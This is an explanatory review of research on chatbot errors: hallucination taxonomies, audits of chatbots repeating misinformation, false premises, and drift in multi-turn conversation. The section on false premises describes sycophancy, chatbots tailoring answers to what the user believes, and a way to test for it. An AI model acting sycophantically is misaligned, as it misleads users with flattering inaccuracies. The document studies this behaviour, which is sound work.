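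The words "recall" and "inference" also suggest causes that the annotators did not test. They had to decide whether the error involved one fact or several. Messi played for Barcelona until 2021, so a model trained on older text could have accurately recalled a fact that was out of date.

Xu and colleagues trained programs to detect these errors using about 90,000 examples. Some were correct answers, and the rest were correct answers into which OpenAI's GPT-4o had inserted one error of a chosen type. The test set contained 1,124 answers with errors, each approved by two annotators, and an equal number without errors. The largest detector, which has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), distinguished faulty from correct answers 89.1% of the time. It chose the right label, either an error type or "no hallucination", 83.1% of the time.

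The detector did badly on plain factual errors, which those averages don't show. The table gives the share of each type of factual error that the detector labelled correctly, and its F1 score out of 100, which also accounts for false alarms. The last column gives the F1 score when the researchers added a relevant Wikipedia passage.

| Type of error | Share labelled correctly | F1 | F1 with Wikipedia |
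|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall error | 32% | 35.9 | 37.8 |
| Factual inference error | 17% | 26.9 | 52.2 |
| Fabricated entity | 74% | 81.5 | 98.0 |
| Fictional attribution | 55% | 70.5 | 87.9 |

The detector often marked both kinds of wrong fact, inference errors and recall errors, as correct. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its limited background knowledge. That explanation makes sense for inference errors, since adding a Wikipedia passage nearly doubled the detector's score on them. The passage hardly helped with recall errors, perhaps because it did not always contain the relevant fact.

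These results may not mean that inventions are easier to catch in everyday use. GPT-4o generated the errors on request, and a phrase like "Sapphire Lattice" may stand out more than the inventions chatbots produce unprompted. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic errors don't capture the full variety of natural ones. Each type of factual error also had only 54 to 74 test examples.

Bekhouche and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling errors that a model made without being asked to. They asked Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a model designed mainly for Arabic, 4,000 Arabic questions, 1,000 each on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Experts found errors in 1,789 answers and marked 2,419 spans, each the shortest stretch of text that fully contained an error.

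Their scheme has five broad types and 22 narrow ones. Factual contradictions, such as wrong names, dates or numbers, made up 58.9% of the labelled spans. Factual fabrication, meaning invented entities, sources, events or explanations, made up 11.1%. Another 27.4% were context inconsistencies, such as claims that the evidence didn't support or that cited the wrong source. Irrelevant or unintelligible text accounted for 1.5% and faulty logic for 1.1%.

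The mix of errors varied widely by subject. Contradictions made up 92.6% of the errors in science, 79.8% in history and 59.1% in geography, where fabrications made up 28.7%. Geography also had the largest number of marked errors (806), so it probably supplied most of the fabrications in the collection. The overall figure of 11.1% is therefore a poor guide to how often even this model invents things, because a different choice of subjects would change it.

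In Islamic knowledge, 60.9% of errors were context inconsistencies, some of which might count as fabrications in another scheme. Bekhouche and colleagues classify an unsupported claim about a real person as a context inconsistency, while Xu and colleagues would probably call it a fictional attribution. The categories are close even within the Arabic scheme. In one published example, an answer cites the wrong Qur'an verses about shipbuilding and names Moses as the shipbuilder instead of Noah. The paper labels this wrong source attribution, but naming the wrong prophet fits "entity error", a type of contradiction, at least as well.

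Reviewers who rechecked the experts' labels mostly agreed with them. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.92 for whether an answer contained an error, 0.86 for the broad type of error and 0.80 for the narrow type. These figures are high, but the reviewers were checking records the experts had already annotated, which may have raised agreement.

### Sorting errors by what was in the training data

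A developer who wants to prevent errors needs to know why they happen. More training text might help if a fact was missing from the model's training text, but it is less likely to help if the fact appeared there many times and the model still gets it wrong.

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tried to sort errors by cause. They gave 14 models, which are now old, 10,923 prompts for nine tasks, including writing code, summarizing news, finding scientific references and describing historical meetings. Programs split each of the roughly 150,000 answers into small units and checked every unit against a fixed source. Error rates depended heavily on the task, and GPT-4's was 3% for summaries but 86% for a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a large number is prime.

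The researchers then searched large collections of training text for some of the errors and sorted them into three types:

- **Type A:** the training data contained the correct fact.
- **Type B:** the training data contained the false claim, or contained a statement that becomes false out of context.
- **Type C:** the training data contained neither.

An error can belong to both type A and type B. The web contains accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy theories that he was born in Kenya, so a model that gives Kenya as his birthplace has had access to both. Type B includes falsehoods that people were already spreading, but the results for computer code show that it is broader.

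Programmers often use packages, bundles of code that other people wrote. The researchers checked each package a model tried to use against the main public index for Python, and treated any package missing from the index as a hallucination. OLMo, a model with public training data, produced 73 different missing names, and 28 of them appeared in that data. For the largest Llama 3 model, 21 of 29 missing names appeared in C4, a public collection of web text.

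Many of the package names missing from the index came from real code, though most annotators would call them fabrications. Some belonged to modules inside one programmer's own project, and others to packages that had been withdrawn. Some packages appear in the index under a different name. The index search found no match for *rest_framework*, one of the supposed hallucinations, but the code could have been right, because that is the correct name for loading a popular package listed as *djangorestframework*.

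By contrast, when asked about US senators, models often named the wrong college although the right one was commonly available in the training text, which makes the error Type A. The researchers also asked about "famous" meetings between people whose lives did not overlap, such as James Watt, who died in 1819, and Friedrich Nietzsche, who was born in 1844. GPT-4 rejected every meeting, while OLMo accepted 66% of them.

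For each of three models, the researchers sorted 100 invented meetings. They chose Type A if the training text gave both people's dates alongside their names, B if both names appeared in one document, and C if the dates were missing for either person. B was uncommon because the names rarely appeared together. The method is rough, since two names can appear in the same document without anyone claiming that the people met. "Fabrication" can also have two meanings here. Ravichander and colleagues use the word for Type C, but a meeting between Nietzsche and Watt is invented even if the training data contained the dates that rule it out.

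The researchers acknowledge that outsiders can't search most models' training data, a more basic limitation that also led Bang and colleagues to rely on Wikipedia. They used two public collections as substitutes, C4 for the Llama models' training data and OpenWebText for that of OpenAI's models. A match shows that the false name was in circulation, but doesn't prove that the model had encountered it.

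Type A leaves another question open, because a model can train on a fact without storing it in a usable form. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates errors about facts a model never saw from errors about facts it saw but stored imperfectly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish between facts the model hasn't stored and facts it has stored but fails to produce.

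They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, and counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied the answer, either by completing the passage or by responding to a question placed at the end. They counted a fact as known only if the model also passed a harder test, giving mostly correct answers to four separate questions, two in each direction. For example, a model might say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

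GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer immediately. Across the models, writing out intermediate reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) similarly reports that, across 16 models and seven languages, supplying only the first token of the right answer corrected a large share of errors.

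Many wrong answers come from models that can produce the right one in other circumstances. The proportion of such errors may be lower for facts outside Wikipedia, because developers are likely to include Wikipedia in training data. An ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish a fact missing from the model from one that the model failed to recall, because both produce a wrong answer.

### Asking the question again

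A simpler way to investigate an error is to ask the same question in other words. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses this to divide wrong answers into three groups. The researchers ask a question once and, if the answer is wrong, repeat it with different wording, instructions and settings for randomness, without adding hints. They then apply these labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one of the new attempts gives the correct answer.
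- **Confabulation:** every attempt gives a wrong answer, with no sign of doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no attempt gives the correct answer, but at least one admits doubt. The paper does not count this as hallucination.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. The paper's idea is that a model may also have the right information but fail to use it because of how a question is worded.

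The researchers tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on general knowledge questions. They wrote 30 versions of each question and found that about ten were enough for fairly stable labels. With ten versions, they classed 62% of the wrong answers as semantic illusions, 36% as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty.

They then added one instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed. Most of the apparent confabulations had therefore depended on the prompt lacking this instruction. Anyone who compares confabulation rates from two studies should check whether both included a similar instruction.

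The distinction helps predict what will fix an error. The paper evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The correction methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. This supports the paper's advice to try rewording a question before building a system to look up more facts.

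The evidence that a semantic illusion reflects stored knowledge is weaker. A question gets this label if the model answers even one rewording correctly, and for the typical question in this group, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%. The researchers checked that the rewordings did not make the right answer more likely, which rules out accidental hints, but a model that guesses repeatedly may still hit the right name by luck. More attempts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the paper treats its confabulation rate as an upper limit on the share of knowledge that the model can't reach.

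*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses repetition differently. Its researchers asked a model the same question ten times and grouped answers that meant the same thing. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. In the simplest version,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If all ten answers name Portugal as the country of fado music, *H* is 0. If five give one meaning and five another, *H* is about 0.69, using natural logarithms. A high value suggests that the model is answering arbitrarily, which is this paper's meaning of "confabulation".

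Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. But it sometimes flags correct answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Both were right, but the method counted them as different meanings and flagged a confabulation. It also can't detect an error that a model repeats every time.

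The use of "confabulation" for arbitrary answers continues in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, which applies the word to answers that conflict when someone repeats a question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, the word means nearly the opposite.

### Can the text alone reveal the cause?

The wording of a false statement usually doesn't show whether the chatbot got a fact wrong or invented it. If a chatbot says that the Great Wall is 900 kilometres long, an atlas will show that the figure is wrong, but not whether it came from a mistaken web page, a correct page that the model failed to use, or a guess. There are occasional clues. One of the NeurIPS citations lists its author as "Firstname Lastname" and its identifier as "to be updated", which looks very much like an unfilled template.

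Another citation from that set shows how easily a guess about cause can go wrong. It names a nonexistent paper, "Neuralrgb-d", and Ansari classes it as a total fabrication. But the same false citation had appeared in an early version of someone else's paper, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the citation there and reproduced it. That is possible, but confirming it would require checking the model's training data, and a person could also have copied the reference by hand.

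Ravichander and colleagues are careful to treat a false claim found in training data only as evidence that a model could have learned it there. To establish the cause, researchers would have to compare what happens with and without the suspected source.

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) come close to such a comparison and find a source of error that the three HALoGEN types leave out. Many models write out reasoning before they answer. During one stage of training, developers reward the model when its final answer is correct, which also reinforces whatever claims the reasoning contains. In the paper's example, a model correctly names Mount Everest after wrongly stating in its reasoning that Everest is in Arizona.

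Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models in this way and collected false claims from reasoning that had led to correct answers. They then tested whether later versions of each model would pick those claims in multiple-choice questions. On average, the models picked a claim 4.83 percentage points more often after producing it and receiving the reward. For false claims from questions that were not part of the training, the increase was only 0.17 points. The models retained claims they had retracted in their reasoning about as well as those they had not.

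The effect is small, and choosing a false option in a quiz is different from volunteering it in conversation. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the reward strengthened the false claims. Someone who later searched the original training text for such a claim might find nothing and classify it as Type C, even though the model had learned it during training. An annotator with only the answer and a reference could confirm that Everest is not in Arizona, but could not tell where the claim came from.

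## When a chatbot repeats misinformation

Evaluators who can't search a model's training data can still check whether people were spreading a false claim before the chatbot made it, because fact-checking organizations publish records of such claims. A match shows that the claim was already circulating, though not where the chatbot learned it. The Moon myth counts as misinformation in this sense because people were already spreading it, unlike the wrong length for the Great Wall.

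The broadest use of "misinformation" covers any false content. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026) describes an audit of chatbots and "medical misinformation" that measured accuracy, references and readability, so the word seems to cover every kind of inaccurate answer. A third use covers only false content that could cause harm. In *What's the harm?* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact treats falsity and harm as separate questions. AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, and it asks how many of them actually hurt anyone.

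The same answer can be misinformation in one sense but not in another. If a chatbot invents a dangerous dose of a medicine, the dose is false and harmful, but nobody was spreading it before. The Moon myth has circulated for decades but is unlikely to injure anyone. "Disinformation" usually means falsehoods that people spread deliberately. The term describes the people behind a claim, so a chatbot can repeat disinformation without intending to deceive.

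### Starting from a false claim

An ordinary test of facts can miss misinformation, because a chatbot may answer thousands of encyclopedia questions without being asked about a subject that has a popular rumour. Evaluators therefore start with a claim they know to be false, write a question that gives the chatbot an opportunity to repeat it, and record whether the chatbot debunks the claim, repeats it or declines to answer. Searching the answers for the claim's wording isn't enough to tell these apart, because a good debunk usually restates the claim.

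TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, is the best-known early test of whether models repeat misinformation. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance, and are written so that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The paper introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because its training data makes that answer likely. For instance, a model might say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because people often write that it does. HALoGEN later included a similar category for errors that appear in the training data.

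The best model in 2021 gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. This fits the idea that models imitate what people write, since larger models do so more accurately, mistakes included. The choice of questions complicates the result, because the creators had tested about half of them on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped most of those it got right. But larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording, which suggests that the misconceptions caused their worse results.

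TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering. TruthfulQA therefore also reports how many answers were both truthful and informative.

TruthfulQA is now more useful for its central idea than as a test of new chatbots. Its questions and answers have been public for five years, so models can learn them in training. Turner and Kurzeja also showed in 2025 that simple rules could choose the right option in the original multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. Its creators have since released a version with two options per question. A fixed list of old misconceptions also can't show how a chatbot will respond to a new rumour.

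### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested leading chatbots on recent rumours since 2024, at first every month and later every quarter. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* sets out the procedure:

1. Analysts choose ten claims from the company's catalogue of provably false claims spreading online. The subjects are politics, health, international affairs, and companies and brands.
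2. They write three prompts about each claim. A neutral prompt asks for the facts, a leading prompt assumes that the claim is true and asks for more detail, and a malicious prompt tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation.
3. They give all 30 prompts to each chatbot.
4. They label each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation.

In June 2026, for example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. A neutral prompt about this claim might ask whether Ukraine bombed the monastery, and a leading prompt might ask why Ukraine bombed it. A malicious prompt might ask for a news report on the Ukrainian attack, perhaps with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

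A debunk refutes the claim or identifies it as misinformation. In a non-response, the chatbot does neither and says something like "I do not have enough context to make a judgment". The misinformation label covers answers that repeat the claim, either as fact or with only a caveat urging caution.

The table gives average results for three audits. The debunk figures for the two August audits are the remainder after subtracting the other outcomes.

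| Audit | Misinformation | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise in false answers to web search. Chatbots stopped declining to answer and began drawing on unreliable pages, some of which propagandists had created for chatbots to use. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the same changes made chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts.

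The headline about doubling is correct but incomplete. In a press release, NewsGuard (2025) also reported that a broader fail rate, which counts non-responses as failures, fell from 49% to 35% over the same year. Chatbots debunked more claims than before, but the share of their responses containing misinformation also rose, from about 26% to 35%. Whether users were better off depends partly on what they would have done after a refusal. Someone who would have looked up a fact check was probably safer with the older chatbots.

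The rate was lower the next year, at "more than 28%" for 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May, but its public summary, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), gives no rate.

### Ten claims at a time

Ten chatbots and 30 prompts produce 300 answers, but all of them concern the same ten claims, and chatbots that search the same web will often go wrong on the same ones. Each claim accounts for a tenth of the answers, so replacing a hard claim with an easy one could move the average by several points. Because NewsGuard tests claims while they are spreading, the claims also change from one audit to the next. A difference between two audits can therefore reflect harder claims as well as worse chatbots. The rates for June 2025 and January 2026 are almost identical, with a rate of 35%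 in between, so it is hard to see a trend.

Another objection is that the prompts are not typical, because two-thirds of them assume the falsehood or ask for it. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that some real users arrive with assumptions or agendas, and that propagandists use chatbots to produce false stories in bulk. These are good reasons to include such prompts, but they don't justify giving each type a third of the weight. The 35% figure therefore doesn't estimate the share of news answers that mislead ordinary users.

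Malicious prompts also measure something different from the other two. A person who asks for a fake news report presumably knows it is fake, and a chatbot that writes one has done what the user wanted. The report may mislead other people later, but the chatbot's error, if it made one, was agreeing to help.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how the American broadcaster and NewsGuard tested six chatbots in July 2026 without using malicious prompts. They asked each chatbot one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Google objected that such questions are "rare" in normal use and that many of the answers marked as failures gave useful context and links.

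NPR checked whether the start of each answer corrected the claim, whether the body accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether the conclusion was right. It labelled an answer a debunk if it passed all three checks, a complete fail if it passed none, and "muddled" otherwise. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count answers like this as debunks, and this one would probably count as misinformation under NewsGuard's rule about caveats. That seems right, since many readers would stop before the sixth paragraph.

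NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, which few audits do. The comparison matters because a failure rate of a quarter looks less alarming if the usual alternative is worse. The chatbots left false narratives completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often.

The most detailed academic criticism of NewsGuard concerns a separate report from March 2025, which found that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal on misinformation, objects that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its labelling rules. It also says the report used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and mixed claims that chatbots had repeated with claims they had flagged as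 disinformation.

For its own test on 22 April 2025, the study used 13 prompts, five of them adapted from NewsGuard's report, on four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland. Running each prompt four times per chatbot in each country produced 416 answers, of which only 21 (5%) supported the false claim.

When a replication conflicts with its results, NewsGuard generally replies that chatbots change and new debunks appear online, so a test weeks or months later will probably produce different answers. That is plausible here, because the second test took place weeks after NewsGuard had publicized the claims. However, it probably does not explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%, since the tests also used different prompts and labelling rules. NewsGuard says it has given researchers newer claims and prompts on request, but outsiders would need the original set to work out how much each difference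 mattered.

Both sides agree that chatbots are most at risk when reliable information is scarce. The Harvard journal study found that chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only in response to narrow questions about details missing from mainstream coverage. It calls such a gap in reliable information a "data void". NewsGuard's June 2025 audit similarly noted that reliable reporting on breaking news was often scarce or late. The two sides disagree about whether propagandists are deliberately exploiting these gaps to influence chatbots, and a count of false answers can't settle that.

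NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results. It sells data that AI companies can use to avoid false claims, and it promotes its own news chatbot by citing competitors' failure rates. This makes independent tests more valuable, though it doesn't mean NewsGuard's labels are wrong.

### Before and after a fact check

If chatbots repeat rumours because they can't find reliable information, publishing a fact check should help. Full Fact (2026) tested this in August 2026 by asking chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after it published articles on them.

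Full Fact listed 39 errors. Before its article appeared, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok all treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real, and Grok still did so afterwards. Two Gemini models continued to treat a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Another continued to misidentify a video of a September 2025 march as one held in May 2026.

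These cases show that a published correction is sometimes not enough. The chatbot has to find the article and recognize that it is about the same picture, which may be difficult if the user uploads the image without a caption. The list of later mistakes is shorter than the list of earlier ones, but Full Fact did not report how many answers it collected, so the lists can't provide an error rate or show how much the articles helped.

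Some of the errors are misinformation only in the broadest sense. People were sharing a video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates with a false caption. When asked about it, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that AI had generated the video. The footage was real, so this was a new error rather than a repetition of the caption. Grok also said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, which is a factual inaccuracy. Fake images are harder to classify. A chatbot that calls one genuine endorses a falsehood that people are spreading, but its answer may be based on the picture alone and not on the rumour.

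### False premises in the question

A false premise is something untrue that a question takes for granted. "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" has one, and all six chatbots in the NPR test pointed it out. This may have been easier than usual because the attack was major news and reliable reports were easy to find.

Less obvious false premises cause many more errors. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on questions based on the same day's BBC reporting. Models that answered 88–96% of well-formed questions correctly got only 19–70% right when the questions contained subtle false premises. The most vulnerable model accepted invented facts 64% of the time. Noticing a false premise and finding the right answer are partly separate abilities, since the model that was best at detecting false premises ranked second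 in accuracy on these questions, behind a model that was worse at detecting them.

When a chatbot accepts a false premise, its answer can be hard to classify because it may contain more than one type of error. Suppose it replies that Ukraine bombed the monastery because soldiers were storing weapons there. The claim that Ukraine was responsible is misinformation, because pro-Kremlin outlets were already spreading it. If the chatbot made up the claim about weapons, that claim is a fabrication. An annotator can record both errors by labeling each claim separately, but has to choose one if the whole answer gets a single label.

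If the evaluator invented the false premise, a chatbot that accepts it isn't repeating misinformation in the narrow sense, because nobody was spreading the claim. The error is a factual inaccuracy or, as with the imaginary animals in HalluLens, a fabrication. The 64% figure therefore isn't comparable with NewsGuard's misinformation rates, even though both tests involve chatbots agreeing with something false.

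A third possibility is flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy. It means fitting an answer to what the user seems to believe or want to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Training on human ratings can encourage it, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Sycophancy explains why an error occurred, so a sycophantic claim can also be misinformation or a factual inaccuracy.

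Comparing a chatbot's answers to a neutral question and a leading one gives some evidence of a tendency to please the user. A chatbot that repeats the monastery claim in both cases probably has bad information. If it debunks the claim when asked neutrally but accepts it when asked why Ukraine did it, the wording changed the answer. Even then, the cause may be something else. A web search based on the leading question could return more pages that blame Ukraine, and the chatbot may have relied on them.

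An evaluator could separate these explanations by giving the chatbot the same question and search results each time and changing only what the user claims to believe. If the chatbot blames whichever country the user blames, Ukraine or Russia, the search results can't explain the difference, and sycophancy becomes the most likely cause.

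## Answers that miss the question or drift from it

An answer can be free of inaccuracy, fabrication and misinformation and still be useless to the person who asked. Pérez-Esteve, Guilabert and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Home Care*, tested three chatbots on ten tasks that people face when caring for an older relative at home. In the insulin scenario, GPT-3.5 repeated how to give the injection instead of addressing the errors that carers make. The instructions might have been correct, so an evaluator has to read the question as well as the answer to see that they answered a different question.

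Padding is true material that the user did not need, in an answer that does address the question. A chatbot might say correctly that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon, then add four paragraphs on Ming taxes. The evaluator again needs the question, but must also judge sentence by sentence what this user could have used, and two evaluators may well disagree. Pérez-Esteve and colleagues found more information than necessary in four of the ten scenarios for GPT-3.5 and Copilot, and in two for GPT-4o.

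A chatbot can also drift off topic gradually. Suppose a user is planning a trip to the Great Wall with small children and keeps asking what else the family should know. The chatbot recommends an easy section and mentions its watchtowers, then explains how soldiers used them to signal, then describes the Mongol raids they signalled about. Each reply follows from the one before, so an evaluator who judges one turn at a time might pass them all and miss the drift across the conversation.

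Finally, a chatbot can stay on the topic but stop following an earlier instruction or role. *My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, 2025) quotes a complaint that a professional assistant in a work app suddenly started using slang and emojis. The evaluator has to find the original instruction, which may be many turns back or in set-up text that the user never saw.

A chatbot can fail in this way even when it remembers what the user said. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, describes a case where Grok 4.5 took account of the user's cat and the danger from lilies, but still recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. Someone who read only the list of flowers would not notice the error.

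### Where schemes put irrelevance

One approach treats irrelevance as a breach of the rules of conversation. In lectures in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect contributions to be relevant, and to be as informative as necessary but no more. The insulin answer breaks the first rule and the paragraphs on Ming taxes break the second, though Grice suspected that the rule about relevance might already cover excess information.

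Al-Otaibi, Alotaibi and Alsalmi (2025), in *Communication Errors in Human–Chatbot Interactions*, count ignoring a question as a communication error. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 six Arabic requests for mental health support and found 102 errors in its replies, mostly grammatical errors or repetitions. They also describe a study of 129 Italian customer-service conversations, in which ignoring questions or feedback was among the customers' most common errors, while the chatbots made most of the errors of changing the topic.

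Other schemes compare the answer with the request. Zhang and colleagues classify irrelevance as a conflict with the input, while Huang and colleagues classify it as a type of faithfulness hallucination. *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) instead lists "incorrect relevance judgment" among failures to handle multi-turn conversations. Its examples include failing to connect a request with earlier turns and failing to infer what a shortened request omits.

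Massenon and colleagues list "nonsensical/irrelevant output" as one of seven types of hallucination. Their example is a user who asked a story generator for a science fiction plot and received a list of farm animals. Pérez-Esteve and colleagues, by contrast, put misunderstood questions in a separate category and reported no hallucinations, because they use the word only for invented content. An answer like the list of farm animals would therefore raise the hallucination rate in the first study but not in the second.

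### Is a true but irrelevant answer a hallucination?

One argument for counting off-topic answers as hallucinations is consistency. Many researchers already count a summary as hallucinated if it adds something true that the article doesn't contain, so it is hard to see why an answer that strays from the question shouldn't count too. Massenon and colleagues also argue for categories based on what users notice, because developers can turn those complaints directly into tests.

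A true but irrelevant answer may also mislead. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood pressure drug, and the chatbot replies that ibuprofen is available without a prescription. People assume that a reply is relevant, so the user may wrongly conclude that the combination is safe.

The main argument against counting such answers as hallucinations is that a hallucination should involve a false claim. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* takes this view, and the list of farm animals doesn't claim anything false. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, similarly separate factual hallucinations from context drift, a slow movement away from what the user wanted. The remedies also differ, because better documents won't help a chatbot that used correct facts to answer the wrong question.

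For counting errors, the argument against the broad meaning of "hallucination" seems stronger. An evaluator can record the ibuprofen reply as a misleading omission without calling it a hallucination, and the reply about farm animals misleads nobody. Labelling truth and relevance separately also takes little extra work. Readers can't split a single published rate into its parts, but if the two labels are reported separately, those who prefer the broad meaning can still combine them.

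### What users complain about

Massenon and colleagues looked for such errors in app store reviews. They started with about 3 million reviews of 90 apps, written between 2022 and 2024, and kept about 350,000 that contained words such as "chatbot" or "answer". Of these, about 20,000 also contained words from a second list, which included "made up", "irrelevant" and "off-topic". A program then ranked the reviews, and two researchers read 1,000 of them and confirmed 350 reports of hallucination.

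Of the 350 reports, 38% concerned incorrect facts, 25% nonsensical or irrelevant output and 15% fabricated information. Irrelevant answers therefore seem to bother users a good deal, but the 25% also includes nonsensical ones, and there is no separate figure for answers that were intelligible but off-topic.

These percentages are shares of complaints, not error rates. Calculating an error rate requires the number of faulty answers and the total number of answers, and app reviews provide neither. Most people who receive a bad answer don't write a review, and many don't notice the error. A user who asks for a science fiction plot and gets a list of farm animals can see at once that the answer is wrong, but may not notice that a book title is invented. Irrelevant answers could therefore easily make up a larger share of complaints than of errors, and fabrications a smaller share.

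The researchers were unlikely to see complaints that used none of the listed words. Their ranking also favoured angry language and ratings of one or two stars, so it is not very informative that the confirmed reports averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI. The researchers read only the complaints, not the conversations, so they could not check whether the chatbot had really made the error.

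Some of the paper's figures conflict. It says that 65% of the reviews the program prioritized were confirmed reports, but 350 out of 1,000 is 35%. It also describes the 1,000 reviews both as a random sample from different types of app and as the top of the ranking. The overall prevalence of 1.75% is 350 divided by 20,000, which is correct only if none of the 19,000 unread reviews reported a hallucination.

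### One problem in five messages

Controlled experiments can show how often chatbots go wrong in conversation, because the researchers know what the user wanted. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks that normally fit in one message and spread the same information over several. The first version of the paper (2025) gives this example, in which each sentence arrives in a separate message:

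1. How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?
2. He's preparing for a snowball fight with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs per hour.
4. He's trying to get to 60 total.
5. The problem is that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but eight melt in that time, so Jay needs five hours to collect 60. A chatbot that answers after the fourth message will probably say three hours. If it keeps that answer, it has failed to account for the melting. Laban and colleagues often found that models proposed full solutions too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their earlier attempts.

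The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, arithmetic and summaries. Another language model simulated the user and selected which piece of information to reveal next. On average, performance was 39% lower than when the model received the original task in one message. The scoring was generous, since a model that answered several times got credit for its best attempt.

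In a control condition, models received all the pieces as a list in one message and reached 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explained little of the loss.

To find out what had changed, the researchers ran each task ten times and calculated two figures from the scores:

- **Aptitude** is the 90th percentile, roughly how well the model does on a good run.
- **Unreliability** is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between good runs and bad ones.

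A model that scores 90 on good runs and 40 on bad runs has an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 50. Giving the task over several messages instead of one lowered aptitude by about 16% but raised unreliability by 112%. The models could often still solve the task, but their success varied much more from run to run.

GPT-4o averaged 93.0% on four of the tasks when given the full instructions at once and 59.1% when they arrived in pieces. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message raised the average to 65.3%, and a single recap at the end raised it to 76.6%. Making the models' word choices less random made little difference, because a small change in an early reply could still alter everything after it.

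Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the root cause is misunderstanding what the user wants, not a lack of ability. The modest fall in aptitude and the success of extra training both fit this view. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to imitate their own single-message answers when the same information was spread over several messages. The models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance.

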